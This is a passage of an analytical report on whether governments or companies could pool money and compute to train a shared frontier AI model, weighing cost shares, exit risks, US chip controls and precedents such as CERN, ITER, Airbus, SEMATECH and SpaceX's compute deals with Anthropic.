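The EU would pay 84% of the coalition's bill under a split by GDP, so it would be in Big Atlantis's position. Olson and Zeckhauser note that a large member's threat to stop contributing is hard to believe, because it would lose the most if the alliance failed. Alliance treaties seldom settle how members will divide the cost, so large members lose much of their bargaining power when they sign. The EU should therefore insist on fixed shares before it signs. It could also withhold the next model from a country that doesn't pay, an option that NATO's large members lacked.

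### CERN, Airbus and ITER

Supporters of a joint model often cite international projects that have outlasted many governments: CERN, Airbus and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France.

| | CERN | Airbus | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | States, in proportion to national income | Partner companies, at first with repayable government loans | The EU about 45% and six other members about 9% each, mostly in parts |
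| Speed | Large Hadron Collider approved in 1994, first beam in 2008, three years late | A300 agreed in 1969, in airline service by 1974 | Agreed in 2006, with the start of operation delayed from 2016 to 2034 |
| Cost overruns | A 2001 review added 480 million Swiss francs to a 2.6 billion franc collider | Delays to the A380 cut expected profits by €4.8 billion | Construction cost rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion |
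| Exit | Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983 | Britain left in 1969 and returned in 1979 | Members other than the EU may leave after ten years but still owe their share of construction |

None of these projects doubled in cost every year. CERN spends roughly 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, and a member can expect to pay about the same next year. ITER's cost roughly quadrupled over 18 years, which governments regard as a notorious overrun, but a bill that doubles every year quadruples in two years even if nothing goes wrong.

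Airbus is the closest match, because it has to pay for new designs repeatedly, and sales of each aircraft help to fund the next. But it can sell a design for decades. The A320 entered service in 1988, and Airbus still builds updated versions of it. Airbus took until 2003 to deliver more airliners than Boeing, and a coalition would need Airbus's kind of revenue much sooner, because a frontier model can fall behind within months.

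Satellite navigation is a better precedent for the motive. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone drove Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived one and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. So governments have paid to protect themselves against being cut off by an ally. But Galileo was slow. Private investors failed to provide the money the EU had counted on, and the system began its first services in 2016, eight years later than planned. The delay mattered less than it would for AI, because a navigation satellite works for more than a decade.

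### A better offer from Washington

The United States could weaken a coalition by making one member an attractive offer. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. An exemption would cost Washington almost nothing but could be worth billions to the recipient. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a coalition, because they depend on American security guarantees.

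Such offers already exist. In late June 2026, days before it lifted the order against Fable 5, the United States announced an expansion of Pax Silica, its own partnership on AI supply chains (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Australia, one of Leicht's likely founders, had signed the partnership's first declaration in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates has accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. According to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, which means many potential members have American ties to lose.

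Leicht proposes two ways to hold the members together. They would hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they couldn't take back, and they would own shares in the company that they would lose if they left early. A simple calculation shows how much these would help:

smallest tempting offer = chance of success × (value of the model + value of the shares) − payments still avoidable

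Suppose a member has $20 billion left to pay. A finished model would be worth $40 billion to the member, and the member's shares would be worth another $20 billion, but both would be worthless if the project failed.

| Chance of success, in the member's view | No shares to lose | Shares to lose | Shares to lose, and everything paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $10 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion |
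| 50% | Any offer | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| 25% | Leaves without an offer | Leaves without an offer | $15 billion |

Shares give members the most reason to stay when the project is going well. They are worth little when it is struggling, which is when members are most likely to leave.

Payment in advance works even then, but governments would find it much harder to accept. Half of Leicht's $500 billion budget is $250 billion, and the EU's 84% share of that would be about $210 billion, roughly its entire annual budget. Parliaments usually approve spending annually and don't like to give up the power to stop it. Staff can also resign, and a member could take control of a data centre on its own territory. ITER's treaty has a milder rule, under which a member that leaves still owes its share of construction, but the other members would have to collect that debt from a sovereign state.

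### Elections and national work shares

A new government can stop paying even if Washington offers it nothing. The United States left ITER in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. For 2008, the US president asked Congress for $160 million for ITER, and Congress approved about $11 million. In 2009, an Austrian minister announced that Austria would leave CERN, and the chancellor reversed the decision within days.

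If three members each had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all three would remain after four years would be only 28%. With 29 members, each one's annual chance of leaving would have to be about 1% for the group to have similar odds of staying intact. Some departures would matter more than others, since the project could survive without Malta but probably not without Germany.

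The coalition would be most vulnerable before it had anything to show voters. Leicht expects the alarm that started the project to fade, and AI to become less popular, during the two or so years before the coalition has a frontier model. The $80 billion in his budget for political compensation might calm a dispute over electricity prices, but it is less likely to persuade a party that campaigned against the whole project.

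Members will also want jobs and contracts in return for their money, which can make a project slower and more expensive. Airbus divided the A380 among French, German, British and Spanish sites. Engineers in Hamburg used an older version of the design software than their colleagues in Toulouse, and the wiring they made didn't fit. The resulting delay caused most of a €4.8 billion loss of expected profit. ITER divides even single components between members. South Korea is making four of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel, and Europe the other five.

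A coalition can spread data centres among its members more safely than it can spread a research team. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core sites to bring enough talented people together. Leicht would spread the company across several cities and add some data centre locations for political reasons.

The coalition may need to spend some of its money in member countries to keep them as members. Olson and Zeckhauser found that countries contribute more to an alliance when their contribution also brings them a benefit of their own. A member that hosts a data centre has a reason to keep paying even if it doubts the model. The coalition could therefore put some data centres in less suitable places, while still hiring researchers without regard to nationality.

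### If the United States restricts chips

Both plans for a coalition depend on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members will keep getting them and say that reducing this dependence would require a parallel investment in chip-making. Leicht thinks getting the chips would be harder than building the data centres. The US government can already legally block exports, most of the supply comes through one American company, Nvidia, and other American customers would buy any chips the coalition couldn't.

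Leicht's answer is a threat of retaliation, which he calls a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, members would stop supplying equipment and materials that American companies need. The strongest threat involves ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Japan and South Korea could add memory chips and other supplies if they joined. Leicht hopes this would lead Nvidia to lobby the US government, which would only have to let existing sales continue. Nvidia wants more customers and can't get its chips made without these suppliers.

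The threat has several weaknesses. An American ban would stop deliveries to the project at once, while chip factories could keep using the ASML machines they already have. If the project bought its 3 million chips at a steady pace, a ban after one year would leave it with 750,000. ASML could hurt the factories faster by withholding spare parts and maintenance, but many of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, whose cooperation the coalition wants. ASML also makes the light source for its machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company.

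The Dutch government would have to order ASML to give up sales for the sake of a project in which the Netherlands would pay about a twentieth of the cost. The Netherlands would be an obvious target for a separate American offer. It has restricted ASML's exports to China under pressure from Washington before.

Leicht calls the plan a highly risky bet because it relies on American officials thinking that the project will fail and isn't worth a fight. If it began to succeed, they might accept some damage to their own supply chain to stop it. He adds that members would be using their best leverage on this project when they could instead use it to negotiate access to American models.

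*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) supports that alternative, recommending that some countries use control over a scarce part of the supply chain to secure continued access. It considers scenarios that differ in how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheap alternatives. Such control is valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable if progress is fast and the gap is large. A joint model would also be worth the most in that case, so the coalition would face the hardest choice about how to use its leverage.

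Washington's November 2026 rule so far requires chip licences for five countries, none of them among Leicht's likely founders. Buying early would give the coalition some protection, since Washington can't easily disable chips that are already in European data centres. But those chips would fall further behind newer ones every year.

### Who would use the model?

Governments could pay for the first model, but customers would eventually have to help pay for its successors. Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier "helps for about three months". After that, the coalition would compete with American companies that have large sales teams, popular products and existing contracts with business customers.

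If serving customers cost 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, a coalition spending $125 billion a year would need about $147 billion in revenue to break even. That is 40% more than OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in September 2026. If the coalition's revenue had to cover only research compute, at today's leading level of $10 billion, it would need about $12 billion, but that amount would grow every year with the research bill.

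The first customers would probably be the members' own governments and companies with strict security requirements. Abecassis and colleagues see an unmet need for AI that such customers can control and rely on. A bank or hospital may accept a slightly weaker model if no foreign government can switch it off. The coalition could also appeal to countries that distrust both American and Chinese suppliers.

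These customers may not bring in enough money. They can already run open-weight models on their own machines, or buy from European developers such as Mistral. In December 2026, BMW, Siemens and Mistral agreed to develop AI models for vehicle design and safety testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The agreement shows that European manufacturers want specialised models from a European supplier, but it is little evidence of whether they would pay for a general model at the frontier.

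Leicht accepts that members might have to push their companies to use the joint model even when American ones were available, which he admits would be a "recipe for disaster" if the joint model was worse. If companies with $5 trillion of annual output had to use a model that made them 0.5% less productive than the best alternative, they would lose $25 billion a year. That is a fifth of the project's cost, and it wouldn't appear in the project's budget. Members could limit the damage by requiring the model only in government work and guaranteeing to buy a fixed amount of it. Their treasuries would then be the main customers, so the revenue would partly be another form of subsidy.

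Sceptics can also point out that the United States has a commercial reason to keep selling. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes it costly to cut customers off. The June order showed that the government can override that interest, but a coalition's sales would depend on how often customers expected the government to do so.

### What governments have funded by December 2026

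No group of governments has funded a project on the scale Leicht describes. The seven-country European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest in form. It is to receive 100 million GPU-hours of computing a year, in addition to initial funding of more than €1 billion, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote from another outlet's report. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year, roughly half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer.

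At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing would be worth $200 million a year. If it comes on top of EFAI's funding, EFAI will have about $430 million a year in total, or 4% of what a leading developer spends on research compute. With chips like the H100, a year's allocation would be enough for about one training run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what xAI probably used for Grok 4. EFAI plans to use the allocation to study new kinds of model, including models of the physical world. Libnanews reports that private partners have promised most of EFAI's money but not yet provided it.

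The Commission has also chosen a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages (Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* calls it a frontier model). Because anyone will be able to use the model, countries outside the EU will benefit without paying.

Other European plans are larger but less certain, or don't pool money for one model. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reported in September that nineteen EU countries want to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. They are using an EU scheme that lets governments subsidise projects of common European interest. Each government normally pays companies in its own country, which avoids arguments over who subsidises whom but also divides the work by country.

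The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, with a target of €50 billion for AI and other technologies. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, points out that the fund depends on private money that the EU can't command. Gupta finds that the EU tends to meet its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market for it, and to miss them when it relies on private investors. If that pattern holds, a firm promise to buy the coalition's model would help more than another investment fund.

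At the Paris summit where EFAI began, eight large companies presented projects that the French presidency said could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. That figure is a forecast of benefits, not a spending commitment. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

Governments can agree on AI rules or closer cooperation without deciding who will pay for the next training run. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to encourage more cooperation between middle powers.

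Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether these smaller efforts are useful steps. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would be worthwhile even if it didn't reach the frontier, because it would bring researchers home and leave members with good data, better infrastructure and more capable public services. They also argue that members would lose little if AI progress slowed. Brookings likewise thinks middle powers can preserve meaningful choice by working together, even though none can match the United States or China alone.

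Leicht thinks a half-sized project would produce only another subsidised follower, which wouldn't protect its members if Washington restricted the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski do recommend pooling resources within a region, but alongside negotiated access to American models, open-weight models as a fallback and local capacity to run them. For countries starting with little, they estimate that running models locally, adapting them to national needs and controlling their own data would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A country could pay that alone, so it would keep those benefits even if its partners stopped paying for a joint model.

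## Can firms pool compute instead?

Companies can share computers without a treaty, and leading AI developers already do so on a large scale. In 2026 SpaceX rented an entire data centre to Anthropic, although its own model, Grok, competes with Anthropic's Claude. But each company still trains its own model, so both pay the fixed cost of training. To avoid that duplication, they would have to merge or form a joint venture.

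| Arrangement | Chips | Fixed cost of training | Model | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a rival | One firm uses the other's for a fee | Each firm pays its own | Separate | Separate, apart from the rent |
| A cloud company invests in a developer | The developer rents the investor's | The investor supplies part of the money | The developer's, though the investor often resells access | Partly shared |
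| Merger | One owner | One firm pays once | One | One |
| Joint venture to train one model | Members contribute or rent them together | Members split one bill | Every member can use it | Shared or separate, depending on the contract |

### SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic

SpaceX and Anthropic signed the deal in May 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, lists the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Anthropic gets about 325,000 Nvidia chips across the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 sites and keeps all rights to its models and data.

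The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's terms with those in Anthropic's prospectus, and TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) gives the same October figures.

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December |
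| Total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

The June price was about $5.30 per chip-hour, but many of the chips are faster than an H100. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents in some 220,000 chips. If each of the 105,000 faster chips does the work of 2.5 H100s, Anthropic was paying about $3 per H100-equivalent hour. That is the top of the range Denain and Wu assumed for developers' costs, which fits Epoch AI's suspicion that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

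Either company can end the deal, so it is much less secure than its total value suggests. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. SpaceX was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic.

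SpaceX depended on Anthropic for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). That is about $5 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic spent on short-term capacity in the same quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied most of that capacity.

Anthropic depends on SpaceX too. At the full price, it will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as its entire compute bill from July to September. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, Amended* that either side could end the arrangement before Anthropic's longer-term capacity is ready. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would lose the first part of the capacity by early April 2027.

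### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX had built far more capacity than its AI revenue could support. Its AI division, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It also spent $7.7 billion on new equipment and buildings that quarter. Anthropic had about twice as much compute at the end of 2025 and nearly six times as much revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

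Renting out the chips brings in money at little extra cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for Colossus 1's 300 megawatts would cost about $18 million a month, so most of the initial monthly rent of $1.25 billion could go towards equipment SpaceX had already bought. That rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the division's operating loss at the start of the year.

Technical problems may also explain the spare capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of delays on the links and mismatched chips. SpaceX moved its training to Colossus 2, while Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A site that is awkward for one huge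 training run can still answer millions of separate requests. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's features by March, but they brought in too little revenue to pay for the chips.

Google also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but it said it needed more to meet demand, as The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reported (the title gives the price in Singapore dollars). Together with Anthropic's full payments, this would bring SpaceX about $48 billion a year, more than two and a half times its total 2025 revenue.

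### When the supplier is also an investor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and all rent it chips. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on renting the investor's chips. If those chips cost $6 billion to provide, the investor has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. The developer has paid for its training with shares instead of cash. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that such partnerships often required developers to spend a large part of the investment with the investor.

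This arrangement spreads the financial risk of training a model, because the investor also loses money if the model fails. But the investor usually trains competing models of its own, so the industry still pays the fixed cost several times. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists two dangers of relying on these companies: they could give their own AI products priority when chips are scarce, and they could learn enough about Anthropic's computing needs to compete with it more effectively.

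Investing in a company doesn't necessarily give the investor control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company holding only these shares can profit from Anthropic's success but can't vote to make it share its models or methods.

### Why leading developers don't train together

Sharing a model would remove the main difference between two developers. In the earlier example of a price war, two developers each had 50 million users, charged $80 a year and earned $500 million after paying $1 billion for training. If they trained one model together, each would save $500 million, but their customers would have little reason except price to choose one over the other. A fall in price from $80 to $70 would cancel the saving.

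The developers could prevent this by agreeing on a price or selling the model through one company. Competition authorities would probably treat the first as a cartel and review the second much like a merger.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Under the rental agreement, Anthropic doesn't have to tell SpaceX how it trains Claude. Engineers working on a shared model would have to explain their best methods to each other. Both companies could use those methods in later models, so the better developer would give away more than it received.

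Both companies have also arranged their ownership so that a few people control decisions. Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the ordinary votes after its stock market listing, while a trust can choose most of its directors. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each. Partners in a joint model would have to agree on when it was safe to release, who could buy it and how much to spend on the next one, and neither company is set up to let a competitor veto such decisions.

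### Mergers

A merger avoids these problems because the combined company has one set of secrets, one price and one management, but it also removes a competitor. No two leading developers have merged. xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, when Musk already controlled both.

That merger gave xAI a much richer parent without eliminating a duplicate training programme. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, equal to about 70% of the AI division's loss.

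SpaceX has also tried to combine its chips with another company's customers. In April 2026 it agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, and possibly to develop models with it. SpaceX also got the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and would owe Cursor up to $10 billion in fees if it didn't buy. It has since signed a merger agreement, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX expects that records of how programmers use Cursor will help it improve Grok. The two companies have different things to offer each other, whereas two frontier developers would mostly bring the same things.

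### Do smaller firms have better reasons to pool?

Smaller developers have more to gain from splitting the cost of training, since few can pay it alone. But renting chips has made it easier for them to stay independent. Quartz (2026) reports that Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month for chips in Colossus 2. That is $1.8 billion a year, within the range estimated earlier for a follower one year behind the frontier.

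Reflection can also leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, as Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported. Nvidia has invested $800 million in the company, enough to pay the rent for a little over five months. As long as investors provide this much money, a founder has little reason to share control with other start-ups. Even four companies the size of Reflection would together have only $7.2 billion a year for compute, less than a leading developer spends on research alone.

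Companies from different industries can share a model more easily than competitors can. In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams of companies and universities to build national models. The team led by SK Telecom, a phone company, includes the games company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and 42dot, Hyundai's software subsidiary. It has built a model with 519 billion weights, which SK Telecom and Krafton can both use without taking each other's customers. But government support helped bring these teams together, and their models are not at the frontier.

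The Trillion Parameter Consortium is a research collaboration that Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and dozens of partners launched in November 2023. Its members include national laboratories, universities, supercomputer centres and companies such as Intel and Nvidia, and they exchange methods for building and testing large models for science. Despite the name, they are not building one shared model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), and they don't pay into a common training budget. The collaboration can save them some duplicated research, but each member that wants a model still has to find the money and chips to train it.

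### SEMATECH

American chip makers pooled money when they feared losing their industry to Japan. In 1987, fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH to improve chip manufacturing. Together the members contributed about $100 million a year, and the US government contributed about the same. The government's share totaled roughly $870 million by the time its funding ended in 1996. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

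SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods, so it shifted its attention to their equipment suppliers. All the members needed better machines, and they could buy the same ones to make different chips. For AI developers, the equivalent would be sharing work on data centres, software or tests, while each trains its own model.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9%, which suggests they avoided some duplicated work. American companies also regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much of that recovery SEMATECH caused, because South Korean memory makers were taking business from Japan at the same time and Intel's processors were selling extremely well. Three of the fourteen founding members had left by 1993.

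SEMATECH also cost far less than a frontier model. If all fourteen members had paid the maximum, it would have collected $210 million a year from them, enough for about eight days of a leading developer's research compute at today's rate.

### What competition law allows

US law is fairly favorable to joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Partners that notify the authorities within 90 days of signing generally owe only the actual damage if they later lose a private lawsuit, instead of the usual three times that amount. This protection doesn't cover exchanging information about prices, costs or sales unless the research requires it.

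Under guidelines from 2000, American authorities would not normally challenge joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. They withdrew those guidelines in December 2024.

The European Union exempts many research agreements from its ban on deals that restrict competition. Companies that already compete qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign. All partners must have access to the final results, and they may not use the agreement as cover for fixing prices. If they also sell the results jointly, the exemption normally continues for seven years after the product first reaches the market. A venture with a larger share isn't automatically illegal, but the partners must be able to show that customers benefit and that competition survives.

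These rules hinder the market leaders most. By Du's rough estimate, OpenAI alone has 34% of the market for running language models. A group of small developers would probably stay below the EU's limit, as would a group of banks or manufacturers that don't sell AI models.

### Could a group of customers pay for a frontier model?

The most plausible members of a company consortium are therefore businesses that use AI but don't sell it. They would benefit from a cheaper model without having to compete over it, and they could redirect money they already spend.

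Like a coalition of states, a consortium of firms would need about $12 billion a year to cover $10 billion of research compute, if serving users cost as little as it does at Anthropic. With another $5 billion for staff and other expenses, its members would need to be spending nearly $18 billion a year on models, about a sixth of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in September 2026. This also assumes that the consortium's model would be as good as the ones its members already use. The members would have to keep paying their current suppliers until it was ready.

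A compute pool that charged annual fees as SEMATECH did, at 1% of sales, would need members with combined sales of $1 trillion to raise $10 billion a year. If the cost of research doubled every year, they would owe 8% of their sales by the fourth year, which is more than many manufacturers earn in profit. Before the first training run, members would have to commit to several years of rising payments or find outside investors to cover the increases.

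The consortium would need equally firm contracts for its chips, because a supplier that could take the chips back on 90 days' notice could stop a research programme halfway through. Like a coalition of states, the consortium would also need one team in charge of technical decisions and a rule for members that stopped paying.

Firms could much more easily afford to follow the frontier at a distance. BMW and Siemens, which are already working with Mistral on specialised models, have combined sales of more than €200 billion a year. One per cent of that would cover the hypothetical follower's research programme at today's cost. They would still have to decide whether their own model was worth $1 billion or $2 billion a year more than an open-weight model they could download for free.
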